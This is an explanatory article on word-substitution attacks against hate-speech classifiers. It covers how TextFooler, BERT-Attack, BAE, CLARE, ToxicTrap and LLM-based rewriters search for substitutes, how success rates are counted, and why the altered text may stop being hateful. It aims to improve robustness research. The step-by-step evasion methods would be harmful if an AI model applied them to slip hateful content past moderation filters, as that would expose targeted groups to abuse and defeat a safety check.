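# Label preservation in word-substitution attacks on hate-speech classifiers

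## What the attack changes and what it must leave unchanged

A hate-speech classifier is a program that classifies text as hateful or not hateful. Social-media platforms use these classifiers to find posts for removal or review, and developers of large language models use them to clean training data and check what their models produce. People who post hateful material have a reason to evade them, so researchers test how easily small edits defeat them. One common test is the word-substitution attack, an automatic search that replaces individual words, usually with near-synonyms, until the classification changes. The classifier under attack is called the target classifier.

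A high success rate in such a test shows a serious fault in the target classifier only if the altered text is still hateful. After enough substitutions, a hateful sentence may become merely rude, meaningless, or harmless, and a classifier that lets it through is then correct. Only people can determine whether the text is still hateful, but the success rate is usually computed without anyone reading it.

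Whether a remark is hateful depends on its target. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight classifiers on text from language models. They followed the United Nations' definition, which covers communication that attacks or demeans people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another identity factor. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free moderation service, classifies hateful content about chess players as harassment rather than hate, because chess players are not a protected group.

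### From score to verdict

A classifier's model gives each text x a score s(x) between 0 and 1. The classifier's verdict f(x) is "hateful" if s(x) is at least a chosen threshold t, and "not hateful" otherwise. With the same model, a text that scores 0.45 is classified as hateful at a threshold of 0.37 but not at 0.5.

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the HateBench experiments and attacked three classifiers. They set the threshold at 0.356 for Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, at 0.5 for TweetHate, an open model for tweets, and at 0.37 for OpenAI's moderation model. They also measured how the threshold affects the F1 score, which falls with both missed hate and false alarms. TweetHate's score barely changed over a wide range of thresholds. Perspective and OpenAI's model had a clear peak, while two of the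 open models, HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain, performed well only within a narrow range.

The meaning of the score is not fully settled. OpenAI describes it as the model's confidence that the text belongs to a category, and warns that policies built on scores may need recalibration as the company upgrades the model. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets a Perspective score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, which no real stream of comments resembles. Researchers also chose thresholds study by study, often without reporting them.

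Hartmann and colleagues also object to using Perspective's main score to measure hate. That score measures toxicity, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make someone leave the conversation. A rude remark about someone's cooking can be toxic without being hateful. If an experiment uses the toxicity score as the classifier's verdict and then asks readers whether the text is hateful, it compares judgments of two different things. Shen and colleagues at least list a closer definition for Perspective, which covers negative or hateful comments about someone because of their identity. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active only until December 31, 2026, so researchers won't be able to rerun their attack on it after that.

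An attack only needs to bring the score below the threshold, so a text that starts just above it needs very little editing. Becker and colleagues found that 6 of the 120 texts in the original HateBench attacks needed no editing. Shen and colleagues had selected the texts using a lower threshold for OpenAI's older moderation model than the one they used in the attacks, so the model already classified those six as not hateful. Becker and colleagues think the mismatch probably inflated the success rates.

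### The formal definition

An adversarial example is an altered text x′ that satisfies

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and h(x′) = h(x),

where h(x) is the label that people give the text. The classifier's verdict has changed and the human label has not. Without the requirement on h, the definition would cover every edit that turns an insult into a compliment.

Published definitions differ in how carefully they treat h. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million altered texts, formally require the verdict to change and add that "ideally" the edits are so small that a person would label both versions the same way. Shen and colleagues bound the size of the edit, ‖Δx‖ < ε, with ε small enough that people do not notice the change. Such a bound makes sense for images, where an attacker can shift pixels too slightly for anyone to see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating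 Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, pointed out that text has no clear equivalent, since a reader can always tell two different strings of words apart. They proposed replacing the bound with a list of constraints, each a yes-or-no test on the pair (x, x′). They count an attack as successful only if it changes the verdict and passes every test.

The attack program can check without human help whether the classifier's verdict has changed. It submits a trial text to the target classifier, receives a score, and tries again until the score drops far enough. In the HateBench experiments, TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack, averaged between 207 and 329 queries per text, depending on the target classifier.

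Checking the human label would require a person to read every trial text, so attack designers often use a sentence-similarity score instead. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is used as a proxy for shared meaning. People check only a small sample afterwards, if at all. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tabulated the human checks in fifteen papers on individual attacks. Three papers had none, eight relied on between two and six people, two did not give a number, and only one used more than twenty. So for nearly all the texts counted in a published success rate, h(x′) = h(x) is an assumption.

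The assumption can be badly wrong. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on automatic measures. But when human judges reviewed a sample of its texts, they found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The sample was hard because nearly all of it came from attacks on a model trained to resist such edits. The judges also assessed meaning rather than labels, and a text can keep its label even when its original meaning is lost.

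### Label, meaning and style

Label preservation means that people put the altered text in the same class as the original. Meaning preservation means that they think it has the same meaning, and style preservation means that it keeps the original's register and fluency and still looks human-written. A substitution can violate any one of these without violating the others.

Morris and colleagues illustrate their constraints with a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes only the meaning, since the line is still good Elizabethan English and neither version is hateful. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" asks the same question and isn't hateful either, but it fails on style because it no longer sounds like Shakespeare.

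Substitutions that change only the correct label are harder to find, because the label usually follows from the meaning. They can occur when the label depends on word choice. If the task is to classify sentences as British or American English, changing "The lorry broke down" to "The truck broke down" changes the correct label but not the meaning or register. Morris and colleagues give a similar example, in which the task is to distinguish modern from Early Modern English and replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

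Researchers sometimes test whether an attack preserves the label and then conclude that it preserves the meaning. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack for settings that allow few queries, had ten volunteers mark the sentiment of altered film reviews. Their answers matched the original labels more often for this attack than for rival attacks, and the paper concludes that the attack preserves the original semantics. But the volunteers judged only sentiment, which can stay the same when the meaning changes. For example, a review altered to praise the costumes instead of the acting is still positive.

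An altered text that keeps its meaning will nearly always keep its class, while the reverse is much less certain. Meaning preservation is therefore the stricter test, and an altered text can fail it and still expose a fault in the classifier. Shen and colleagues used a check between the two, requiring annotators to confirm that the altered text was still hateful and still targeted the same identity group.

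What an attack must preserve depends on the claim it is meant to support. Label preservation is enough to show that a classifier made a mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues ask for more because they care about the effect on readers. In their view, an attack poses a real threat only if people understand the text as intended and do not suspect that a computer altered it; awkward vocabulary, for example, gives a phishing email away. Morris and colleagues argue that whether suspicion matters depends on the setting, and observe that people who download a pirated document do not mind alterations as long as they can read it. Hate speech seems closer to the pirated document, because a clumsily worded insult is still insulting.

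### Which texts researchers attack

Attacks on hate-speech classifiers usually start from texts that people have labelled hateful and that the target classifier already flags. One reason is that if the classifier is wrong about the original text, a changed prediction may simply correct the mistake. Morris and colleagues therefore require in their definition that the classifier predict the original correctly.

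The other reason is that people who post abuse want it to pass as harmless, while few people want harmless text to be flagged as abuse. Asthana and colleagues restricted their attacks on abuse classifiers to toxic, correctly flagged texts for this reason. In a footnote, they allow for an exception in which someone tricks another user into posting text that sets off the abuse filter, to get that user banned. Shen and colleagues were stricter and drew their 120 texts from those that all three of their target classifiers flagged.

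This choice simplifies the human check. The original is already agreed to be hateful, so a reader only has to judge whether the altered version is hateful too. It also narrows what the results cover, because the attack statistics exclude hateful texts that the classifier missed before any editing. TweetHate missed about a fifth of the hateful texts in the HateBench collection (its recall, the share of hateful texts it caught, was 0.808).

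### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the fraction of attacked texts on which the target classifier's verdict changes. Shen and colleagues define it as the fraction of adversarial hate speech that classifiers "misclassify as non-hate", but this assumes that people would still label the altered text as hate speech, which the rate does not measure.

Many papers also report the share of words changed, as a measure of how light the edits were. In HateBench, the two purely word-level attacks changed 10% to 12% of the words on average. A low share is weak evidence that the label survived. In an example from Asthana and colleagues, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". That one-word change turned criticism into praise, so the classifier's new label, positive instead of negative, was correct.

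The human-checked success rate is the share of all attacked texts that change the verdict and also pass a stated human check. Suppose an attack runs on 100 hateful texts and changes the verdict on 90, and readers still call 63 of those 90 hateful. The attack success rate is 90% and the human-checked success rate is 63%. Some studies show readers only the texts that changed the verdict, as Asthana and colleagues did, and report the share that kept the label. In this example that share is 63 out of 90, or 70%, and it has to be multiplied by the attack success rate to give the human-checked success rate.

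The classifier may be right about the other 27 texts. They began as hate speech, the edits took the hate out, and the classifier stopped flagging them. In an extreme case, an edit might replace a nationality with "chess players". The result would no longer be hate under OpenAI's definition, so a classifier that stopped flagging it would be applying the definition correctly. The classifier may also be wrong about some of the 10 texts it still flags. If the edits removed the hate from those texts too, it is now flagging harmless text, and neither rate includes that error.

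Texts like the 27 can also distort comparisons between attacks, because an attack with looser constraints has more words to choose from and so changes more verdicts. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than that of an older method, GeneticAttack, but GeneticAttack did better when Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same constraints. When they tightened TextFooler's constraints to match human judgements of meaning and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

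The classifier may be right about the 27, but this is uncertain because h(x′) summarizes several people's answers, and people differ. Shen and colleagues labelled their collection by majority vote among up to three annotators, while Asthana and colleagues took the median of five ratings. In *PersonaHate* (2026), a collection of synthetic hate speech, pairs of annotators averaged 0.411 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 complete agreement. Ratings also vary with who the readers are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that, other factors being equal, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times higher for participants who identify as LGBTQ+. A different panel might judge some of the 27 hateful and some of the 63 not hateful, so a human-checked success rate is hard to interpret without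 knowing what question the readers answered, how many readers there were and how their answers were combined.

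## How models choose the substitute words

Every word-substitution attack needs a rule for picking the words to change and a source of replacements. Most published attacks pick the words with a greedy search, which takes the best available step each time and never undoes it. Their sources of replacements differ much more, and the source strongly affects whether the altered text keeps its meaning.

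### The greedy search

TextFooler set the usual pattern. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who can submit texts to the target classifier and read its scores but knows nothing about its internal workings. The search begins by measuring how much the score depends on each word. It deletes the word w, submits the rest of the text, and records how far the score falls:

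I(w) = s(x) − s(x without w).

The search sorts the words by I(w), largest first, and drops function words such as "the" and "when". Then it takes the first word on the list, collects candidate substitutes, discards those that fail its filters, and submits the text once with each remaining candidate in place. If no version changes the classification, the search keeps the swap that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word. If at least one does, it keeps the successful version most similar to the original and stops.

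Suppose the target classifier rates film reviews, s(x) is the score for "negative", and the threshold is 0.5. The review is "The plot is dull and the acting is clumsy", which scores 0.92. (All numbers here are invented.) The score falls to 0.61 without "dull", 0.70 without "clumsy", 0.89 without "acting" and 0.90 without "plot". The search therefore starts with "dull" and then tries "clumsy".

| Word | Candidate | Score with the candidate in place | What the search does |
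|---|---|---|---|
| dull | boring | 0.94 | rejects it |
| dull | dreary | 0.88 | rejects it |
| dull | slow | 0.71 | keeps it, as the lowest score |
| dull | blunt | not submitted | filters it out, as the wrong sense of "dull" |
| clumsy | awkward | 0.63 | rejects it |
| clumsy | ungainly | 0.46 | keeps it and stops (similarity to the original 0.95) |
| clumsy | uneven | 0.41 | rejects it (similarity to the original 0.91) |

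"Uneven" gives the lowest score, but the attack chooses "ungainly" because it also changes the verdict and stays closer to the original. The resulting sentence, "The plot is slow and the acting is ungainly," is still a bad review, so the classifier's new verdict is wrong. The attack took 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and six for the candidates.

Because the search stops at the first success, seven of the nine words stay unchanged. Replacing "plot" with "story" as well would have lowered the score to 0.38, but the predicted label would have been the same, and each further swap could lose the meaning. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed ten words or fewer per review on film reviews averaging 215 words.

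The ranking also reduces the number of edits needed, because the attack starts with the words that matter most to the classifier. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, a BERT classifier still got 68.3% of short film reviews right after the attack, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

Because of the stopping rule, the altered text often scores only a little below the threshold, so a small change in the threshold can turn a success into a failure. At a threshold of 0.45, "ungainly" would have failed, and the search would have chosen "uneven", which is further from the original.

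### Neighbours in a word-vector space

TextFooler takes its candidates from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. Programs compute the vectors from the contexts in which words occur, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. This makes synonyms hard to pick out, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in much the same sentences and so get similar vectors too.

TextFooler uses word vectors corrected with the method from *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016). The method uses lists of known synonyms and antonyms to move the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart. For each word to replace, TextFooler collects up to 50 of the nearest words in the corrected space whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7.

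Counter-fitting deals with many antonyms, but each word still has only one vector, whatever the sentence around it. A word with several senses therefore brings in neighbours from all of them. In one case that Jin and colleagues found, "shows" became "testify" in a sentence about a man showing someone ransom money. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of a restaurant with "poor" service, where a context-free synonym might be "broke". It also reports that TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", which is not an acceptable paraphrase.

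### Words that fit the gap

A masked language model avoids substitutes that make no sense in context because it uses the whole sentence. It is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, and it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling a given gap. An attack can hide a word and take the model's most probable replacements as candidates.

The model's predictions for a hidden word fit the grammar and the topic, but nothing in its training makes them preserve that word's meaning. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, "the food was good" becomes "the food was bad". Once "good" is hidden, the remaining words don't indicate whether the writer enjoyed the meal. People write both sentences, so a well-trained model should give both words a high probability. Antonyms are natural candidates under this method because they fit the same gaps.

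Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, tried to reduce the problem by leaving the original word visible. They point out that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. When "cat" is visible, the model's predictions for that position should stay closer to it. This method also takes less computation, because one pass through the model gives candidates for every word in the text.

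Li, Ma and colleagues generate substitute words with BERT, which does not distinguish antonyms from synonyms. They use a dictionary to filter out antonyms, but only for sentiment classification, and they concede in their conclusion that the candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words. A researcher who applies the published method to hate speech would have to add an antonym filter, and insults have less obvious antonyms than sentiment words do.

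BERT splits rare words into pieces. This probably matters more for abusive posts than for film reviews, since slang and misspellings are often rare words. BERT-Attack handles a split word by trying combinations of candidate pieces and ranking them by how probable they are under the model. With 48 candidates per piece, a word split into two pieces has 48² = 2,304 combinations. The ranking does not measure whether the new word means the same as the old one.

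BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, masks the word to be replaced, then relies on filters to remove bad candidates. It can also insert a new word beside an existing one, instead of or as well as replacing a word. Insertion keeps all the original words, so the altered text usually gets a high sentence-similarity score, but the added word can still change what the sentence says.

CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced, has three kinds of edit. It can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one, as when "New York" becomes "York". For each edit it builds a set of candidates:

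Z = {z : p(z | context) > k and sim(x, x_z) > ℓ}.

Here p is the probability that the masked language model assigns to the word z in the gap, x_z is the text with z filled in, and sim is a sentence-similarity score. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), which reuses CLARE's three edits, gives the thresholds as k = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7. CLARE picks the word in this set that lowers the target classifier's score most. It picks a word for every position before choosing where to edit first, whereas BERT-Attack and BAE choose the position before the word.

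The extra freedom makes CLARE effective. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that on news articles, CLARE succeeded in 79.1% of attacks and changed 6.1% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded in 56.1% and changed 23.3%.

### Filters

The part-of-speech filter, one of two common filters, rejects any candidate from a different word class, so only a noun can replace a noun. It mainly protects the grammar, and it lets "bad" replace "good" because both are adjectives. It can also let through ungrammatical substitutions. Jin and colleagues found a man who "is biking" turned into a man who "is motorcycle", because "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb.

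The other filter uses the sentence-similarity score. If an encoder, usually Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, gives the original text the vector u and the altered text the vector v, the score is

sim(x, x′) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real sentence vectors have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same. The attack rejects any candidate whose score is below a chosen threshold.

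Thresholds are hard to compare between papers. Some use angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the vectors in radians. The vectors above have a cosine of 0.96 but an angular similarity of about 0.91. An attack's settings also differ between its original paper and the software other researchers use. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports on four attacks run with the open-source library TextAttack. It lists a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.936 for BAE, where Garg and Ramakrishnan give 0.8, and a word-similarity threshold of 0.5 for TextFooler, where Jin and colleagues give 0.7.

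| Attack | Source of candidates | Checks on the candidates in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words in a corrected vector space | word cosine above 0.7, part of speech, sentence similarity |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's top predictions with the original word visible | antonym dictionary, for sentiment tasks only |
| BAE | BERT's top 50 predictions with the original word hidden | part of speech for replacements, sentence cosine of 0.8 |
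| CLARE | masked language model, with a probability above 0.005 | sentence cosine above 0.7 |

The result also depends on which two texts the program compares. Jin and colleagues describe comparing each trial version with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the latest altered version. A program that follows the pseudocode could approve each swap individually even if the swaps together make the text very different from the original.

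The sentence filter removes some bad candidates. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a review describes animated faces as "expressive". TextFooler replaced the word with "affective" when the filter was on and with "diction" when it was off. In another example, the filter allowed "Melrose Place", the name of a television series, to become "melrose spot". The filter weakened the attack only slightly. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews after the attack was 11.5% with the filter and 6.2% without it.

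The filter is weak partly because the similarity score largely follows the number of changed words. Across their classification experiments, Jin and colleagues found that the share of changed words explained 94% of the variation in average similarity. They took this as a sign that both measures are useful, but it also suggests that the score adds little information about which words changed. A single antonym in a long text may barely affect it.

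In Hauser and colleagues' tests, success rates depended heavily on these settings. BERT-Attack and BAE both take about 50 candidates per word from BERT, but the TextAttack version of BERT-Attack requires a sentence cosine of only 0.2. Against the same news classifier, BERT-Attack succeeded on 79% of texts and BAE on 14%. Also requiring a word-vector cosine of at least 0.5 between the original word and its replacement cut BERT-Attack's success rate to 21%. So most of its successes relied on at least one replacement whose vector was not close to the original word's. People who judged the swaps for the study found that few of the words BERT proposed kept the original meaning.

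### ToxicTrap

In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) combined these parts into ToxicTrap, a family of attacks on toxicity classifiers. They compared three sources of synonyms: the corrected word vectors that TextFooler uses, BERT's predictions, and WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings. Some versions also alter individual characters. The attacks can change at most 10% of the words, each substitute must match the original word's part of speech, and the angular similarity must be at least 0.84 (a cosine of about 0.88).

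They attacked only toxic texts that the classifier had flagged correctly, and the attack succeeded only if the new verdict was "benign". For a classifier that can give a text several labels at once, such as "insult" and "threat", the attack had to turn off all the toxic labels and turn on the benign one. Two of their three target classifiers worked on Wikipedia discussion comments. The third sorted tweets into benign, offensive and hateful. The success rates with synonyms alone were:

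| Source of candidates | Comments, toxic or benign | Comments, several labels | Tweets, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nearest word vectors | 86.0% | 84.3% | 33.7% |
| 20 nearest word vectors | 96.8% | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| 50 nearest word vectors | 98.4% | 97.9% | 70.0% |
| BERT's top 20 predictions | 93.3% | 92.7% | 65.2% |
| WordNet | 89.6% | 87.7% | 56.7% |

Attacks succeed more often when they have more candidate words to choose from. The effect is clearest on tweets, where going from 5 neighbours to 20 doubled the success rate. But the extra neighbours are by definition further from the original word, so part of the gain may come from worse synonyms.

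Bespalov and colleagues' examples suggest that some successful attacks are not real classifier errors. They found that BERT's substitutes had removed the toxicity from two of the few altered tweets they examined. In one, BERT replaced an insult with "child", and the attack still counted as a success. Partly for this reason, they recommend word vectors over BERT. None of their three measures of an attack (success rate, number of queries and share of words changed) involves human readers.

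The tweet results are also less informative about hate speech than the column heading might suggest, because only 145 of the 2,042 toxic tweets in the test set were hateful. The rest were merely offensive. Although the limit on changed words was 10%, the attacks changed 18% to 23% of the words in the tweets on average, probably because tweets are short. Replacing one word in a five-word tweet changes 20% of it.

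ToxicTrap also compares greedy search with beam search, which keeps several partly edited versions of a text and develops them in parallel. With character edits allowed, greedy search changed the classifier's verdict on 72% of tweets, using about 48 queries per tweet, while beam search changed it on 90%, using about 442. A failed greedy attack is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is robust on that text.

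Bespalov and colleagues then added altered texts to the training data, a method called adversarial training. On tweets, the success rate of one version of the greedy attack fell from 72% to 11%, while the classifier's recall on ordinary tweets stayed about the same. But adversarial training normally gives each altered text the original's label. If some of the altered texts are no longer toxic, the training teaches the classifier to flag harmless language.

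### Large language models as editors

A large language model can rewrite a text directly, without a list of candidate words. In an early test, described in *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024) gave 643 hateful Twitter posts about immigrants and women to the small open models Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat 3.5. The target classifier was a version of BERT trained to detect English hate speech. All three language models are far weaker than current ones, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

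In the attack by Struppek and colleagues, a language model received a description of the task and a list of its earlier attempts with their scores, then produced a new version. This repeated until the score fell below 0.5 or the model had made 50 updates. The model was told to change a few characters, so the attack was not designed to substitute words. Struppek and colleagues ran each model once without a limit on the size of the changes and once with a limit of ten character edits per step.

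Without the limit, the success rates were 75% for Mistral, 91% for Mixtral and 97% for OpenChat. OpenChat also changed the posts most, with an average of 55 character edits in its successful attempts, against 27 for Mistral. Struppek and colleagues also measured how much of the post survived with a ratio:

1 − (number of edits) / (combined length of both texts).

By this formula, two equally long texts that differ at every character score 50%. OpenChat's average was 49.6%, so many of its edits must have been close to complete rewrites. With the limit in place, its success rate dropped to 45%.

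Struppek and colleagues found that OpenChat sometimes replaced whole words or rewrote entire sentences, which sometimes reversed a post's meaning and made it less offensive. The 97% success rate includes those reversals, so it is an upper bound on the share of posts where OpenChat exposed a classifier error.

Language models can also supply rewrites for a more controlled search, as in TREPAT, an attack that Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025) present in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. TREPAT targets classifiers for propaganda, false claims, rumours and hyperpartisan news rather than hate speech, but the method would work on any text classifier that returns a score.

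TREPAT first splits the text into sentences or phrases and has a language model rephrase each one. It then splits the differences between each rephrasing and the original into separate edits. In Przybyła and colleagues' example, a sentence about food prices yields three edits: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". TREPAT discards edits that only add or delete words, and edits that change more than two thirds of a fragment or more than a third of the whole text. A beam search then applies the remaining edits one at a time, keeping the five best versions at each stage, until the classifier's label changes. If the edits run out first, TREPAT requests new rephrasings of the best version so far.

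Splitting the rewrites lowers the success rate but raises similarity to the original text. On propaganda sentences, complete rephrasings changed a BERT classifier's prediction in 56% of cases, with an average similarity of 0.54 on an automatic measure. Split rewrites changed it in 39% of cases, with a similarity of 0.71. BERT-Attack's results were close to those of the split rewrites, at 35% and 0.72.

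TREPAT's advantage over word-by-word attacks was clearer on long texts, because Przybyła and colleagues allowed only 50 queries per text, a limit chosen to resemble the number of posts a platform might accept from one user in a day. On news articles of about 700 words, BERT-Attack used up its queries without succeeding once, while split TREPAT succeeded on 18.5%. TextFooler averaged more than 200 queries per text in the HateBench experiments, so a similar limit would stop many of the attacks in the literature. Even TREPAT needs the classifier's numerical score, but an ordinary user sees only whether a post was accepted.

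Two linguists compared 350 pairs of altered texts, each with one text from TREPAT and one from the strongest rival attack. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's version closer to the original meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task, and more natural in 40% to 59%. These figures only compare the two versions, and a reader can prefer one even when both have lost the original meaning. On texts where both linguists made a clear choice, they agreed only 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness.

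TREPAT deliberately changes some of the original text's style. Przybyła and colleagues tested several kinds of rephrasing, and those that moved away from the original's register scored best in automatic evaluation. They therefore made news and encyclopaedia text more informal and social-media threads more formal.

The TREPAT paper also reports that language models often used euphemisms to avoid wording that might seem sensitive, toxic or crude. TREPAT's filters removed most of these euphemisms because they differed too much from the original text. In an attack on a hate-speech classifier, a euphemism could easily remove what made the text hateful.

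## Why a near-synonym can change the label of hateful text

Common definitions of hate speech have two elements: a protected group as the target, and hostility towards that group. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) defines hate as "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", such as religion or gender. It presents about 40,000 texts that trained annotators wrote to improve hate-speech classifiers. The United Nations' definition, which HateBench follows, has the same two elements.

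A text needs both elements to be hateful. Let g(x) be 1 if the text x targets a protected group and 0 if it doesn't. Let a(x) be the degree of hostility towards that group, and τ the lowest degree that readers count as hate. The human label is then

h(x) = hateful if g(x) = 1 and a(x) ≥ τ, and not hateful otherwise.

One word can carry either element, so replacing one word can change the label. In these invented examples, every swap uses words of similar meaning:

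| What the swap does | Original | Altered text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group disappears | Foreigners are worthless | Strangers are worthless | hateful, then not hateful |
| The hostility weakens | Foreigners are savage | Foreigners are fierce | hateful, then probably not hateful |
| A slur replaces a neutral group name | Foreigners are friendly | the same sentence with a slur for foreigners | not hateful, then hateful |

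Word-substitution attacks are especially likely to change the group name and the hostile word, because they usually start with the words that most affect the classifier's prediction. If the classifier has learned the definition of hate speech well, those two have the most effect.

### When the group disappears

An edit can stop a text from being hate speech even if it leaves the insult unchanged. Vidgen and colleagues' collection includes the text "your personality is so ugly it could use makeup", labelled not hateful. The hateful version has three more words, which tie the same insult to the woman's race.

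Group names can also have other meanings. Vidgen and colleagues give "the black cat down the road really ruins the neighbourhood" as an example of non-hateful text. If "family" replaced "cat", the sentence would attack people for their race.

Which groups count as protected depends on the definition. Vidgen and colleagues gave their annotators a list of 29 identities to focus on and ruled that men, white people and heterosexuals were out of scope. Under this rule, changing "women" to "men" in a sentence that calls all women untrustworthy changes the label from hateful to not hateful, and their collection contains such a pair. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), who used the collection for experiments in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, disagreed with the not-hateful label but followed it for consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) treats it as an open question whether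 hate speech can target dominant groups. Careful readers could therefore disagree about whether this swap preserved the label.

Replacing one protected group with another keeps the label but changes the meaning. Vidgen and colleagues cite earlier research in which such a swap made classifiers miss hateful text. Missing the altered text is a real classifier error, even though the text is not a paraphrase of the original. The HateBench annotators would have rejected it because they required the target group to stay the same. A later section reports how often the attacks in HateBench lost the target group.

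### When the hostility weakens

In these definitions, hostility is a property of the text, whether or not the writer feels hatred. Brown (2017), in *What Is Hate Speech?*, calls it a myth that hatred is essential to hate speech. Vidgen and colleagues list five types of hate: insulting a group, threatening it, dehumanising it, supporting hateful people or organisations, and "animosity", which covers implicit or subtle abuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses both covert hate speech and the open use of slurs.

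Hate can be implicit, so the hostility sometimes depends on an ordinary word. In Vidgen and colleagues' collection, "My work doesn't cater for people with invisible disabilities" reads as a complaint and is labeled "not hateful". Its paired text, "Glad my work doesn't cater for people with disabilities", is hateful because "glad" turns the complaint into approval of the exclusion. A rule that protected only insults and group names from substitution would still allow "glad" to be replaced.

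Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) argue in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* that ordinary synonym substitution generally weakens offensive language, because an attack that looks for a normal synonym of an offensive word will choose a less offensive one, and the text will lose part of its meaning. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure the effect.

The argument is more convincing for meaning than for the label, because a milder word lowers a(x) but changes the label only if a(x) falls below τ. Vidgen and colleagues asked their annotators to write some hateful texts with uncommon insults, such as "obnoxious" or "abhorrent". These words sound more formal than common abuse, but a text that applies them to a whole religion is still hateful. A substitution is most likely to change the label when all of the text's hostility comes from the replaced word.

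Rusert and colleagues addressed this problem by drawing candidate words from a different source. They took word vectors computed from ordinary tweets and trained them further on deleted posts that offensive-language classifiers had not flagged. They expected those posts to contain expressions people already use to be offensive without being caught. After this training, the nearest neighbours of an offensive word included more such expressions.

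The new vectors did not make the attack much more effective. Rusert and colleagues chose substitutes using one classifier's scores, then tested the altered tweets on other classifiers. When their greedy search used ordinary vectors, the share of offensive tweets that each of four trained classifiers caught fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. When it used the new vectors, the share fell by 26 to 37 points. The main advantage of the new vectors would therefore have to be that they preserve more of the original tweet's meaning and force.

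To test this, Rusert and colleagues had crowdworkers assess 50 tweets altered with the new vectors. Three workers compared each altered tweet with its original, and the majority decided:

| Question | Yes, or easy | Partly, or with some difficulty | No, or hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the altered tweet convey the same meaning? | 31 | 17 | 2 |
| Is the altered tweet easy to read? | 35 | 13 | 2 |
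| Is the original tweet easy to read? | 37 | 13 | 0 |

Readability hardly changed, and 62% of the tweets kept their meaning. With only 50 tweets, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The crowdworkers did not judge any tweets altered with ordinary vectors, so the result doesn't show that ordinary synonyms would have done worse.

No one asked the crowdworkers whether the altered tweets were still offensive. The 17 tweets that kept part of their meaning could have lost the offence or something unrelated to it. In one of them, a joking self-description, "triple threat" became "triple approach", which is clumsy but harmless. The same edit replaced a vulgar word for a woman with a misspelt racial slur against a group that the original never mentioned. A majority of the crowdworkers still judged that the tweet conveyed part of the same meaning, which was reasonable, but their answer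 doesn't show that the swap had introduced a racial slur.

### Slurs and their neutral counterparts

"Dog" and "cur" can refer to the same animal, but only "cur" expresses contempt for it. Slurs for groups of people seem to work similarly. Philosophers of language call the ordinary name for the same group a slur's "neutral counterpart". On the standard view, swapping the two never makes a true sentence false, because both refer to the same people. Philosophers disagree about where the slur's extra force comes from.

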